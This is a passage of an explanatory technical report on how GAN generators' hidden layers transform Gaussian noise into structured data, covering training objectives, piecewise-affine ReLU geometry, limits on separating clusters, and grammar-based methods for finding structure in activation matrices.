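# Interpretability of GAN generators: how hidden layers turn noise into structured data

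## What is a GAN generator, and what does it mean to look inside one?

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of neural networks that learn to produce artificial data resembling a set of real examples, such as photographs of bedrooms or recordings of speech. One network, the generator, turns a list of random numbers into a sample, which can be an image, a sound, or simply a vector. The other, the discriminator, estimates the probability that a sample came from the real data. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method. Once training ends, only the generator is needed, and each new list of random numbers gives a new sample.

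It is hard to see how a generator turns random numbers into a finished sample, because each of its layers outputs hundreds or thousands of unlabeled numbers. Zhou (2021), in *Interpreting Generative Adversarial Networks for Interactive Image Generation*, gave a practical reason to study these numbers. The standard procedure offers no way to change the lighting of a generated bedroom or add a smile to a generated face, and finding such controls requires working out what the numbers represent.

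### How the two networks train

Let z be the latent noise, the random vector that the generator takes as input, usually drawn from a Gaussian or uniform distribution. The generator computes a sample G(z). The discriminator computes D(x), a number between 0 and 1, for any sample x. Goodfellow's team set the two against each other in a single objective:

min_G max_D  E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

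The first average runs over real samples and the second over draws of noise. The discriminator is trained to raise this quantity by scoring real samples near 1 and generated ones near 0. The generator is trained to lower it by producing samples that the discriminator scores near 1. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the two networks to counterfeiters and police who improve by competing. Training alternates between one or more discriminator updates and a single generator update. The generator never receives real samples, and its weights are updated using only the gradient that comes back through the discriminator, which indicates how a small change in each weight would alter the score.

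Early in training, the discriminator classifies generated samples as fake with near certainty, so the term log(1 − D(G(z))) is almost flat. The usual remedy, also in the 2014 paper, is to train the generator to maximise log D(G(z)) instead, which has the same fixed point but gives much stronger gradients at the start.

For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)), where p_data is the distribution of real data and p_g is the distribution of generated samples. With that discriminator, the objective equals −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between p_data and p_g, a measure of difference that is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The generator therefore minimizes the objective when p_g = p_data, and the discriminator then outputs one half everywhere. The proof that training converges to this optimum assumes networks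 of unlimited capacity and a discriminator that reaches its optimum at every step. Real training satisfies neither assumption and often fails. One common failure is mode collapse, in which the generator maps many different noise vectors to nearly the same output.

### What WGAN-GP changes

Some of the trouble lies in the Jensen–Shannon divergence itself. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) gives an example in which the real data lie on a vertical line segment in the plane and the generated data lie on a parallel segment shifted horizontally by θ. The divergence is log 2 for every nonzero θ, so its gradient there is zero and doesn't indicate which way to move the generated segment. The paper proposes using the Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, instead. This is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the probability mass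 moved times the distance it travels. In the example it equals |θ|, so it shrinks steadily as the segments approach each other.

Nobody can compute this distance directly for images, but a duality theorem shows that it equals the largest gap any 1-Lipschitz function D can produce between its average over real samples and its average over generated ones. A function is 1-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than its input does. The discriminator therefore becomes a "critic", whose output can be any real number rather than a probability. To limit the critic's slope, Arjovsky and colleagues clipped each of its weights to between −0.01 and 0.01 after every update, which they called "a clearly terrible way" to do it.

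Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, found that clipping pushes the weights to the two ends of the allowed range and leaves a critic that captures only very simple functions. They dropped it and added a penalty to the critic's loss:

E[D(G(z))] − E[D(x)] + λ E[(‖∇D(x̂)‖ − 1)²]

Here x̂ is a random point on the straight line between a real sample and a generated one, and ∇D(x̂) is the gradient of the critic's output with respect to its input. The penalty pulls the length of that gradient towards 1. The defaults were λ = 10 and five critic updates for each generator update. The method is called WGAN-GP, for "gradient penalty".

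To test WGAN-GP, Gulrajani and colleagues drew 200 network designs at random and trained each on small ImageNet pictures, once with WGAN-GP and once with the standard objective. A design succeeded if its inception score, an automatic measure of image quality and variety, passed a threshold. At a threshold of 5.0, 147 designs succeeded only with WGAN-GP, 42 with both methods, none only with the standard objective, and 11 with neither. At a lenient threshold of 1.0, 192 succeeded with both, so the size of the advantage depends on the threshold. The researchers warned that they had designed the set to show a regime in which their method works.

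WGAN-GP made simple generators trainable, which is useful for studying hidden layers. With the same settings, it trained both a four-layer fully connected generator and a 101-layer residual network on bedroom images. Lu, Mao and colleagues (2019) used it in *Neurally-Guided Structure Inference* to train the small generator whose layers they then examined. WGAN-GP changes only the training signal, so the generator is still a function from z to a sample.

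### Samples but no density

Drawing samples from p_g is easy, but computing its density at a given point is usually impossible. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (Chen, 2026) compares the generator to a deterministic simulator, which specifies how to produce data but not how probable each data point is. Computing the density at a point x would require finding every z that the generator maps to x and working out how much the mapping stretches or squeezes space around each one. Normalising flows, another type of generative model, have layers designed to be invertible so that this calculation stays manageable, but the layers of a GAN generator do not have to be invertible.

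Often the density does not exist. The generator in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (Radford, Metz and Chintala, 2015) turns 100 random numbers into a 64 × 64 colour image, which is a point in a space of 12,288 dimensions. All its possible outputs lie on a surface of at most 100 dimensions, which has zero volume in the larger space, so no ordinary density function can describe their distribution. To estimate likelihoods for their generators, Goodfellow's team had to place a small Gaussian bump on each generated sample and score test data under the sum, a method they admitted performs poorly in high dimensions.

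The same limits apply inside the generator. Researchers have no formula for the distribution at a hidden layer, so they have to estimate it from samples.

### Layers, layer distributions and the activation matrix

A generator with L layers is a composition of functions. Set h_0 = z, and let each layer compute

h_l = f_l(h_(l−1)),  for l = 1, …, L,

so that h_L = G(z). In a fully connected generator, f_l multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds a bias vector and, in every layer except usually the last, applies a nonlinearity. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. The numbers before the nonlinearity are the layer's pre-activations, and the numbers after it are its activations.

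After training, every f_l is a fixed function, so the only randomness left is in z. The layer distribution is the distribution of h_l when z is drawn at random. Mathematicians call it the pushforward of the noise distribution through the first l layers. This means that the probability that h_l falls in a region A equals the probability of drawing a z that those layers send into A. At l = 0, the layer distribution is the noise distribution, which the designer chose. At l = L, it is p_g, which training has pushed towards the real data. The rest of this report is about the distributions in between, and Lu and colleagues accordingly describe a generator as a stack of distribution transformers.

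Collecting data on a hidden layer is simple. Their generator takes noise vectors of 128 numbers and has fully connected layers of 256 units. A researcher can draw N = 1,000 noise vectors, run the generator on each, and record the 256 activations of one layer. This gives a matrix with 1,000 rows and 256 columns. Each row holds the whole layer's response to one noise vector, and each column holds one unit's response to all of them. Because the noise vectors are independent, the rows are independent draws from the layer distribution, and the researcher can generate as many as computing power allows.

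If the generator uses batch normalisation, which rescales each unit by its mean and variance, those statistics have to stay fixed during recording. Otherwise, each row depends on the other noise vectors in the batch. In an image generator, a layer is a grid of positions with many feature maps, each the output of one filter across the grid. One can flatten the grid into a single long row per image or treat each position as its own row. The second choice yields far more rows, but rows from the same image share a z and are no longer independent.

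### Form, information and cause

Researchers put quite different questions to such a matrix, and an answer to one is easily mistaken for an answer to another.

The question of form is what kind of distribution the rows of the activation matrix come from. They might fall into clusters, lie close to a low-dimensional plane, or have heavy tails. We can answer this from the activation matrix alone, without looking at the generator's output.

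The question of information is what can be predicted about the output from a layer's activations, for instance whether the finished bedroom will have a window. Answering it requires labels for the outputs as well as the matrix. In a plain stack of layers, the output is a function of h_l alone, so every layer, including the raw noise, determines the output completely. The question is therefore interesting only when the method of reading the activations is limited, typically to a linear map fitted from the activations to the property. Layers then differ in how accessible the property is to that method.

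The question of cause is what happens to the output when somebody changes the activations and lets the remaining layers run. Recording activations without changing them can't answer this, no matter how many are recorded. A layer's activations might form two sharply separate clusters, but the separation has no effect on the output if the next layer's weights ignore the direction that separates them. Or a unit might predict windows very well only because it varies together with the units that produce them.

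An early experiment on the bedroom generator addressed two of these questions, those about information and cause. Radford and colleagues drew 52 boxes by hand around windows in 150 generated samples. To test for information, they fitted a logistic regression to predict whether a position lay on a window from the activations in the second-highest convolutional layer. To test for cause, they generated new bedrooms with and without the 200 feature maps that had positive weights in the regression. Removing these maps made most of the windows disappear, and other objects took their place, which supports the view that the layer's window-related activations help to produce windows. The second test is blunt, though, because the images were compared by eye and removing 200 maps at once cannot show which of them mattered. Neither test addresses the form of the layer distribution.

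### Why the hidden distributions have to be discovered

The GAN loss depends on the generator only through its output distribution, p_g, because the discriminator receives only finished samples. Two generators with the same p_g therefore have the same loss, however much their hidden layers (h_1, h_2 and so on) differ.

One such pair is a generator and a copy in which one hidden ReLU unit has its incoming weights and bias multiplied by 10 and its outgoing weights divided by 10. Since ReLU(10a) = 10 × ReLU(a), the two produce the same output for every z, but one column of the activation matrix is ten times larger in the copy. The pairing of noise with outputs isn't fixed either. With Gaussian noise, a generator that computes G(−z) produces exactly the same distribution of samples as one that computes G(z). The architecture and training procedure narrow the possibilities, but nobody specifies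 in advance what the middle layers should look like.

Some hidden layers may even do very little. *Scalable GANs with Transformers* (Hyun, Lee and Heo, 2026) builds generators from transformer blocks, the components of modern language models, and reports that deleting early blocks barely changed the images. To fix this, it adds a training signal in the middle of the network. Several stages each produce an image, and the discriminator compares these with real images under added noise, with the heaviest noise at the earliest stage. This is an exception to the rule that a GAN's loss constrains only the final output.

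Diffusion models, another large family of image generators, learn to reverse a process that adds noise to real data in steps. Their designers fix the amount of noise at each step, so the target distribution at every intermediate noise level is set before training starts. A GAN has no such schedule for its hidden layers.

### The generators that researchers have examined

The simplest generators are fully connected, so every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. DCGAN, the 2015 bedroom generator, projects the noise onto a small grid with many feature maps, then enlarges the grid through four convolutional layers. Progressive GAN (Karras, Aila and colleagues, 2017, *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation*) starts training at low resolution and adds layers for finer detail until it generates faces of 1024 × 1024 pixels. BigGAN (2018) is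 a much larger convolutional generator that takes the desired object class as an extra input and feeds portions of the noise into successive blocks. StyleGAN (2018) uses a separate mapping network to turn z into a second latent vector, w, which adjusts every layer of the image synthesis. WaveGAN (2018) adapts the DCGAN design to raw audio. In BigGAN and StyleGAN, layers also receive input from outside the chain, so h_l alone no longer determines the output, but its layer distribution is still well defined.

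GANs no longer lead image generation overall. Hyun and colleagues note that the gains from scaling have come in diffusion and autoregressive models, and that attempts at large GANs have mostly been single models with heavy custom tuning. Their own transformer GAN is the best one-step generator in their comparison on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels. It reaches a Fréchet inception distance of 2.18, where lower means closer to the statistics of real images, against 3.43 for the best one-step diffusion-type model and 6.95 for BigGAN. The best multi-step diffusion model reaches 1.35, but it needs 250 steps with two network evaluations each. The GAN's score may overstate its image quality, because its discriminator was trained to match features from a pretrained vision model, and pretrained discriminators can improve this metric more than they improve the pictures. The generator outputs a compressed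 32 × 32 grid, which a separate, frozen decoder turns into the image, so part of the computation from noise to picture happens outside the GAN.

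## What can one layer do to the distribution it receives?

A fully connected layer's weight matrix and bias can only rotate, stretch, flatten and shift a distribution. A generator therefore needs a nonlinearity, here ReLU, to turn Gaussian noise into a non-Gaussian distribution.

### The linear step

Let z be a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers, and let a = Wz + b be the pre-activations of the first layer. Weighted sums of independent Gaussian numbers are jointly Gaussian, so a is Gaussian too. Its mean is b, because z averages to zero. Its covariance is

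E[(a − b)(a − b)ᵀ] = W E[zzᵀ] Wᵀ = WWᵀ,

because E[zzᵀ] is the identity matrix.

In the small generator that Lu and colleagues examined, W has 256 rows and 128 columns, so its rank is at most 128. The 256 × 256 matrix WWᵀ therefore also has rank at most 128, and the variance is exactly zero in at least 128 independent directions. The pre-activations form an ellipsoidal cloud on a flat sheet of at most 128 dimensions inside the 256-dimensional space. The singular values of W give the cloud's width along each axis.

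A second linear step gives W₂a + b₂, which is still Gaussian, with covariance W₂WWᵀW₂ᵀ. A generator made only of linear layers would therefore output a single Gaussian at any depth, with no clusters or heavy tails.

### What ReLU adds

If a unit's pre-activation is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, ReLU sets the negative values to zero and leaves the distribution above zero unchanged. The activation is therefore zero with probability Φ(−μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. This probability is one half when μ = 0 and about 98% when μ = −2σ, so strongly negative biases produce a layer in which most activations are zero for any given input.

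With two units, ReLU can split a distribution into pieces of different dimensions. Suppose the pre-activations are independent standard Gaussians, which form a round cloud in the plane. After ReLU, a quarter of the samples remain spread over the two-dimensional positive quadrant, a quarter lie on each of the two positive axes, which are one-dimensional, and the last quarter sit at a single point, the origin.

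ReLU can also fold a distribution onto itself. If z is a single Gaussian number and two units compute ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z), the line of possible z values becomes an L along the two axes. If the next layer adds the two activations, the result is |z|, so every positive output comes from two values of z.

Balestriero, Paris and Baraniuk (2020), in *Max-Affine Spline Insights into Deep Generative Networks*, described what happens when many such layers follow one another. Pick a noise vector and note which units are on, meaning that their pre-activations are positive. For all nearby z with the same on–off pattern, each ReLU either passes its input through or outputs zero, which is the same as multiplying by a fixed diagonal matrix D of ones and zeros. The whole network then reduces to one affine map,

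G(z) = Az + c, with A = W_L D_(L−1) W_(L−1) ⋯ D_1 W_1,

where c collects the biases. The noise vectors that share a pattern form a convex polytope, a region with flat sides. These polytopes tile the noise space, and neighbouring affine maps agree where their polytopes meet, so the generator is continuous and piecewise affine. The same holds for its first few layers taken alone.

A layer distribution is therefore a mixture of pieces of the input Gaussian, each moved by its own affine map. The weight of a piece is the probability that z falls in its polytope. *Analytical Probability Distributions and EM-Learning for Deep Generative Networks* (2020) shows that a generator of this kind, with Gaussian noise added to its output, is a continuous version of the mixture of probabilistic principal component analysers, a classical statistical model that describes data as several Gaussian sheets. The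 generator's pieces stop at the polytope boundaries and meet there, a constraint the classical model does not impose on its sheets.

If no two noise vectors give the same output, the density at a point x is the density at the z that produced it, divided by √det(AᵀA), the factor by which A scales volume. Samples are therefore sparser where the map stretches space. This formula gives the exact density on the generated surface, but using it for a given x requires searching for z. Hidden ReLU layers often map different noise vectors to the same output, as in the example above, where a quarter of the samples landed at the origin. Samples concentrated at a single point like this have no ordinary density.

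### Why the dimension cannot rise

The formula for A also limits the dimension of each piece. A product of matrices never has a higher rank than any of its factors, so the dimension of a piece is at most the number of noise inputs and at most the rank of each D_l W_l, as Balestriero and colleagues pointed out. Switching units off can lower this limit. If only 100 of the 256 first-layer units are on in some polytope, its piece has at most 100 dimensions, even though the noise has 128. With random weights and no biases, each unit is on with probability one half, so the number of active units averages 128 and is lower than that for nearly half of the draws.

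Feng, Zhao and Zha (2021), in *Understanding Noise Injection in GANs*, stated the limit in terms of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of a layer's output with respect to z. Its rank gives the dimension of the generated surface and cannot increase with depth. They also argued that typical generators keep losing dimensions with depth. This doesn't follow just from the fact that rank cannot increase, because a layer can also leave the rank unchanged.

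The limit is useful for checking measurements. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) tested a dimension estimator on BigGAN images generated by varying only a known number of noise entries.

A layer cannot increase intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways a sample can vary locally, but it can increase the number of directions that the samples span. In the L-shaped example, one random number determines each sample's position, yet the samples lie along both axes and their covariance matrix has rank 2. Similarly, the activations of 256 hidden units can have nonzero variance in every direction while lying on a folded sheet of at most 128 dimensions.

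StyleGAN avoids the limit by adding fresh random numbers to the activations at later layers, which can raise their dimension. Feng's team suggested that this explains the sharp hair and background detail in StyleGAN's faces.

### Two clusters from one Gaussian

Real data often come in distinct kinds, such as the ten digits, and a generator has to produce them from one continuous cloud of noise. A small network shows how it can come close. Let z be a single standard Gaussian number and let

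x = −1 + ReLU(10z + 1) − ReLU(10z − 1).

For z below −0.1, both ReLU terms are zero and x = −1. For z between −0.1 and 0.1, only the first is nonzero and x = 10z. Above 0.1, both are nonzero, the two 10z terms cancel, and x = 1. The probability that z falls below −0.1 is Φ(−0.1), about 46%, and the probability that it falls above 0.1 is the same. So about 46% of the samples land at −1, another 46% land at 1, and the remaining 8% spread almost evenly between them.

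With slope 100 instead of 10, the middle case covers only z between −0.01 and 0.01, so about 0.8% of the samples lie between the clusters. Feeding x through the original slope-10 function a second time gives exactly the same result, because the slopes multiply. Most of the samples that were between the clusters move to one end or the other. A deep generator can therefore sharpen clusters gradually, without any single steep layer.

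The hidden layer's two activations in this example are ReLU(10z + 1) and ReLU(10z − 1). When they are plotted against each other, the lower 46% of samples sit at the origin, the middle 8% lie on a segment from (0, 0) to (2, 0), and the upper 46% stretch along a diagonal ray from (2, 0). The subtraction in the next linear step collapses the ray to a point, so a researcher would find two tight clusters in the next pre-activations but a point and a ray in the hidden layer's activations.

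A continuous function cannot split Gaussian noise into fully separate clusters, however steep it is. The support of a distribution is, roughly, the region where samples can occur. For Gaussian noise this is the whole space, which is connected, and a continuous function cannot map a connected set onto separate pieces. Two clusters in a layer distribution therefore stay joined by a bridge, though few samples may fall on it. In 1,000 recorded samples, a bridge with 8% of the mass would hold about 80 points, and one with 0.8% would hold about 8, few enough for an analyst to mistake them for outliers. At a slope of 10,000, the sample would most likely contain no points from the bridge, and an analyst could not tell from the data alone whether the clusters were joined.

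### How thin the bridge can be

Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, worked out the least mass that a bridge can hold. Let g be a generator whose Lipschitz constant, or steepest slope, is L. Let A be any set of outputs, let p be the probability that a sample falls in A, and let A_r be the set of all points within distance r of A. Then

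P(g(z) ∈ A_r) ≥ Φ(r/L + Φ⁻¹(p)).

The proof starts from the fact that g stretches distances by at most a factor of L, so if z is within r/L of the region that g maps to A, then g(z) is within r of A. The probability of A_r is therefore at least the Gaussian probability of that region enlarged by r/L on all sides. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, among all regions with Gaussian probability p, a half-space gains the least probability when enlarged. A half-space with probability p has its edge at Φ⁻¹(p), and moving the edge outward by r/L gives the right-hand side.

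In the two-cluster example, let A be the point −1, so p = Φ(−0.1), and let r approach 2, the distance to the other cluster. The right-hand side tends to Φ(0.2 − 0.1) = Φ(0.1), about 54%. That is 8 percentage points more than the cluster holds, so the small network meets the bound exactly. No generator with slope 10 can put equal clusters at −1 and 1 and leave less than 8% of its samples elsewhere. The bound does not depend on the network's depth or the number of noise inputs. Unequal clusters can be separated with fewer samples between them, because the cut runs through a part of the Gaussian with lower density. For a split of roughly 90 to 10, the same slope leaves about 3.5% between.

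An exact match is much harder when the clusters are far apart. To copy an equal mixture of two Gaussians of unit variance centred at −m and m, the generator needs a slope of at least exp(m²/2), which is about 90 for m = 3 and about 5 × 10²¹ for m = 10. Salmona and colleagues trained a GAN and a variational autoencoder, whose decoder also maps Gaussian noise to samples in a single pass, on 50,000 samples from such mixtures. At m = 10, the autoencoder's samples filled much of the gap between the clusters. The GAN reached far steeper slopes and left the gap nearly empty, but it missed parts of both clusters. Each model put close to the minimum mass in the gap that its slope allowed.

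When the researchers used spectral normalisation to keep the GAN's slope below 1, it generated only one of the two clusters. When they instead steered the slope towards 5, 15 and 25, the GAN began to produce both but became more prone to mode collapse. They concluded that steep maps are necessary for separate clusters but also destabilise training. Diffusion models did better on the same data with a fairly gentle network, probably because they apply it many times, so the slope of the whole process can be large. The researchers acknowledge that it is an open question whether photographs form well-separated clusters at all. The success of GANs on faces may mean that faces do not.

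### Samples that fall between the clusters

Tanielian, Issenhuth and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Disconnected Manifolds*, had put a similar limit on precision, the share of generated samples that fall inside the support of the real data. For two equally likely groups a distance D apart, a generator with slope at most L that covers both equally must have a precision α satisfying

α + (D / (L√(2π))) exp(−Φ⁻¹(α/2)² / 2) ≤ 1.

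For D = 2 and L = 10, the upper bound is about 92.1%, and the small network reaches 92.0%. The paper also extends the result to many groups, assuming they take up equal shares of the noise space. If the generator keeps covering a fixed share of the groups, its maximum precision falls towards zero as the number of groups grows, because there are more borders to cross.

To see where the stray samples come from, the team trained WGAN-GP generators on two-dimensional data with 4, 9 and 25 separate groups and mapped the size of the Jacobian across the noise space. Each group had its own region of noise space where the Jacobian was smaller. The Jacobian was large along the narrow borders between these regions, and noise from the borders produced the samples that fell between groups. Balestriero and colleagues saw the same pattern in a GAN trained on 25 Gaussians. Its affine pieces scaled area by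 factors from about 0.002 to 55, and the pieces with the largest factors landed between the groups.

This suggests discarding the samples with the largest Jacobians. On nine Gaussians, Tanielian and colleagues got almost perfect precision by keeping the 70% of samples with the smallest Jacobians. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, discarding 20% raised precision from 91.2% to 93.3% and lowered recall, the share of real data that the generator covers, from 93.7% to 91.8%. This implies that only about one in six of the discarded digits was off target, roughly twice the rate among all samples. The Jacobian therefore identifies bad samples much less reliably on images than on toy data, although the digits with the largest values included shapes halfway between a 0 and a 6.

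*Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) lists two ways to avoid the bridge. Designers can give the generator noise that is in separate pieces, for instance by adding a discrete input, or use several generators, so that each can cover its own group. In the paper's tests on separate line segments, a single WGAN-GP generator learned one connected shape that covered them all, while the multi-generator version learned the separate segments. BigGAN's class label is a discrete input, so its classes need no bridges between them, but a varied class can still contain bridges.

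These experiments covered only finished samples. The bounds apply equally to hidden layers, because the first few layers are also a continuous map from Gaussian noise. But the GAN loss doesn't require a hidden layer to form clusters, so the bounds limit how cleanly it can separate them but don't predict that it will.

### When a defence relies on the generator

The bridges matter to people who use generators to protect image classifiers. An attacker can often make a classifier fail by changing an image slightly. The Invert-and-Classify defence searches for the noise vector whose generated sample is closest to the suspicious image, then classifies that sample instead. This is meant to remove the attacker's changes, because the generator is supposed to produce only realistic data.

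Jang, Jha and Jha (2019), in *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses*, argued that the search can end on a bridge. To allow for noisy data, they compared regions where the density exceeds a threshold. They proved that if a continuous generator's noise is a mixture of fewer Gaussians than the data have separate classes, then at a suitable threshold its output has a different number of dense regions from the data. The generator therefore produces, at non-negligible density, some points that the real data would almost never contain, and the defence can return one of them.

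This is too strong as a general claim about densities. In one dimension, a steep enough continuous function can turn a single Gaussian into an exact mixture of two Gaussians with two dense regions; Salmona and colleagues give the formula. The practical warning still holds for trained generators, whose slopes are limited. A search for the nearest sample can also end on a bridge that random sampling would almost never reach, because the search doesn't account for how rare a point is.

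### A generator small enough to draw

When the noise and the data are both two-dimensional, most of this can be seen directly. *GAN Lab* (Kahng, Thorat and colleagues, 2018) presents a browser tool that trains such a GAN while the user watches. The tool lays a square grid over the noise and draws where the generator sends each cell. Hovering over the generator plays an animation in which the flat grid bends and twists into its final shape, such as a ring. Cells that shrink become more opaque, since they hold the same share of samples in less space, and stretched cells fade. In such a picture, a bridge between two clusters appears as a strip of long, pale cells.

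The tool displays the whole generator, from input to output, as a single box. In one of the paper's examples, a generator with one hidden layer of 14 units learned to imitate two Gaussian clusters. Plotting even that hidden layer directly would require 14 axes.

A grid is also impractical for larger generators. With 128 noise inputs, a grid with only two points along each axis would have 2¹²⁸ points, more than 10³⁸. One can still project samples of the activations onto two dimensions, but two clusters that differ only along one direction merge in any projection that leaves that direction out, and a folded sheet can look like a solid mass. Kahng and colleagues restricted their tool to two-dimensional data because methods that compress many dimensions into a picture add their own complications, which the viewer then has to separate from the network's behaviour.

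## How can the structure of a layer's activations be detected without labels?

Plots become unreliable once a layer has hundreds of units. A researcher can instead fit many candidate structures to part of the activation matrix and compare how well they predict the rest. Grosse, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2012), in *Exploiting compositionality to explore a large space of model structures*, built a system that does this for data of any kind. They tested it on the votes of US senators from 2009 and 2010, with no information about parties. In lecture slides of the same title, Grosse reports that it sorted the senators into 11 groups, none of which mixed the parties. Lu and colleagues later made the search much faster and used it on their small GAN generator.

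### A grammar for matrices

The system describes a data matrix with a formula, such as MG + G, in which each letter stands for a smaller or equally large matrix. There are four letters:

- G is a matrix of independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero.
- M has a single 1 in each row and zeros elsewhere. The position of the 1 assigns the row to a cluster.
- B contains independent zeros and ones, so a row can have several attributes at once, or none.
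- C is a fixed matrix with ones on and below the diagonal and zeros above it. Multiplying by C replaces each row with the running total of the rows so far, which turns independent steps into a random walk.

A formula can add matrices, multiply them, transpose them (written ᵀ), multiply them entry by entry (written ∘) or take the exponential of every entry. Each occurrence of a letter stands for a separate matrix, so the two Gs in GG hold different numbers and usually have different shapes. To generate data from a formula, one draws all the random matrices independently and evaluates the expression.

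Every search begins with the formula G, which treats the data as unstructured noise. A production rule then replaces one letter with a longer expression:

| Rule | What it adds |
|---|---|
| G → MG + G, or GMᵀ + G | clusters of rows, or of columns |
| G → GG + G | low rank |
| G → BG + G, or GBᵀ + G | binary attributes of rows, or of columns |
| G → CG + G, or GCᵀ + G | values that drift from one row, or column, to the next |
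| G → exp(G) ∘ G | heavy tails |
| M → MG + G, B → BG + G, M → B | looser versions of cluster assignments and attributes |

The grammar is context-free, so a rule for a letter applies wherever that letter occurs. The rules therefore build complicated formulas from simple ones, and 2,496 formulas lie within three steps of G.

### Reading the formulas

In an activation matrix, each row corresponds to a noise vector and each column to a unit. Under plain G, the units vary independently of one another and by the same amount.

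MG + G means cluster assignments times cluster centres, plus variation within clusters. Suppose the matrix has 1,000 rows and 256 columns, and there are five clusters. M then has 1,000 rows and five columns, and the first G is a list of five centres with 256 numbers each. Multiplying them copies one centre into each row, and the second G adds the variation around it. The transposed version, GMᵀ + G, groups the units instead of the noise vectors, so units in the same group respond almost identically to every input.

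GG + G means coordinates times directions, plus noise. With ten coordinates, ten numbers per input vector z determine all 256 activations except for the noise term. Apart from the bias, the first layer's pre-activations Wz + b have this form, with z as the coordinates and W supplying the directions. For fixed directions, the rows of GG + G are still draws from a single Gaussian, but with correlated entries. A weight matrix alone can change the structure from G to GG + G, so this change doesn't show that a nonlinearity had any effect.

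Sparse coding takes one more step. Applying the heavy-tail rule to the coordinates gives

(exp(G) ∘ G)G + G,

or "Gaussian coordinates, each multiplied by its own random positive scale, times directions, plus noise". In any row, a few coordinates tend to be large and most are close to zero. Grosse and colleagues took the idea from research on natural images, where Olshausen and Field had shown in 1996 that a small patch is well described as a combination of a few items from a larger dictionary. The items that their model learned looked like edges at various angles.

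In sparse coding, every scale is independent of the others. To relate them, one applies the low-rank rule to the G inside the exponential:

(exp(GG + G) ∘ G)G + G.

The dependent Gaussian scale mixture (dependent GSM) models a layer's activations as Gaussian coordinates multiplied by scales and then by directions, plus noise. The logarithms of the scales have a low-rank form. When one coordinate has a large scale in some row, related coordinates tend to have large scales in that row too. For instance, many edge detectors may respond strongly together in a patch of rough texture, although the sign of each response is unpredictable.

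The letter C has little use in a fully connected generator. The rows of its activation matrix come from independent noise vectors in no meaningful order, so values should not drift from one row to the next. If a search returns CG + G for such a layer, that result is almost certainly wrong.

### How heavy the tails are

The effect of a random scale is easy to calculate. Let x = exp(u)g, where u and g are independent standard normal numbers. For a standard normal u, the average of exp(ku) is exp(k²/2), so

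E[x²] = E[exp(2u)] E[g²] = e²,

E[x⁴] = E[exp(4u)] E[g⁴] = 3e⁸.

Kurtosis is the fourth moment divided by the square of the second, which for x is 3e⁸/e⁴ = 3e⁴. A Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3, so the excess kurtosis of x is 3e⁴ − 3, or about 161.

Such a distribution has more of its values far from zero and very near zero than a Gaussian does. About 0.6% of the values of x lie more than five standard deviations from zero, compared with roughly one in 1.7 million for a Gaussian. About 29% lie within a tenth of a standard deviation of zero, compared with 8% for a Gaussian.

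The heavy tails are less pronounced in the data because each entry of the matrix mixes several coordinates. If an entry is an equally weighted sum of ten independent values distributed like x, its excess kurtosis falls to about 16, and adding Gaussian noise lowers it further. The tails stand out clearly only after a search undoes the mixing.

Dependence between scales is even harder to detect. Suppose two coordinates are exp(u₁)g₁ and exp(u₂)g₂, with independent g₁ and g₂. Their correlation is zero whether or not the scales are related, because the signs of g₁ and g₂ are independent, so an analysis based on the covariance matrix would miss the relation. It appears only in the sizes of the coordinates. The correlation between the squared coordinates is zero if the scales are independent and (e⁴ − 1)/(3e⁴ − 1), or about 0.33, if the scale is fully shared.

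### Fitting a formula one rule at a time

Grosse and colleagues wrote one fitting program for each main type of rule, because writing one for each of the 2,496 formulas would be impractical. For MG + G, a sampler repeatedly reassigns each row to a cluster, given the current assignments of the other rows. It can also create a new cluster, so nobody has to choose the number of clusters beforehand. For GG + G, the sampler alternates between coordinates and directions and can add or remove dimensions. The program for BG + G determines the number of attributes in a similar way. The program for CG + G estimates a random walk from noisy observations. The heavy-tail rule has no special starting method and begins from a random split.

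To build a deeper formula, the system applies the next rule to a matrix it has already estimated. Given answers to 218 questions about 1,000 nouns, from the game 20 Questions, it first chose MG + G and sorted the nouns into 39 clusters. It then fitted a low-rank form to the matrix of cluster centres, giving M(GG + G) + G, and found eight dimensions. The largest dimension separated living from nonliving things, and the second largest separated big things from small ones.

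The second fit took little computing time because it involved 39 centres rather than 1,000 nouns. Most of the computing time goes into applying the first rule to the full matrix, and every formula derived from that rule reuses the result. After each part of the formula has been fitted, a general-purpose sampler adjusts all its matrices together.

### Scoring by prediction

A flexible formula often fits its training data better than a simple one even when the simple one is correct, so the comparison has to account for overfitting. A standard choice in Bayesian statistics is the marginal likelihood, the probability of the whole data matrix averaged over all values of the component matrices. Grosse and colleagues judged it too difficult to compute for so many formulas. They also considered hiding single entries and measuring the squared error of the predictions, but this could not distinguish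 between many of the complex structures. One likely reason is that squared error depends only on the predicted value and not on the shape of the distribution around it, and low rank and sparse coding differ mainly in that shape.

They settled on predictive likelihood, the probability that a fitted formula gives to whole rows or columns held out from fitting. A held-out row can be written as

x = Vᵀu + e,

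where V contains the learned directions or centres, u contains the row's unknown coordinates or cluster assignment, and e is noise. The score is the logarithm of the probability of x, averaged over plausible values of V and u. Columns work the same way with the roles reversed.

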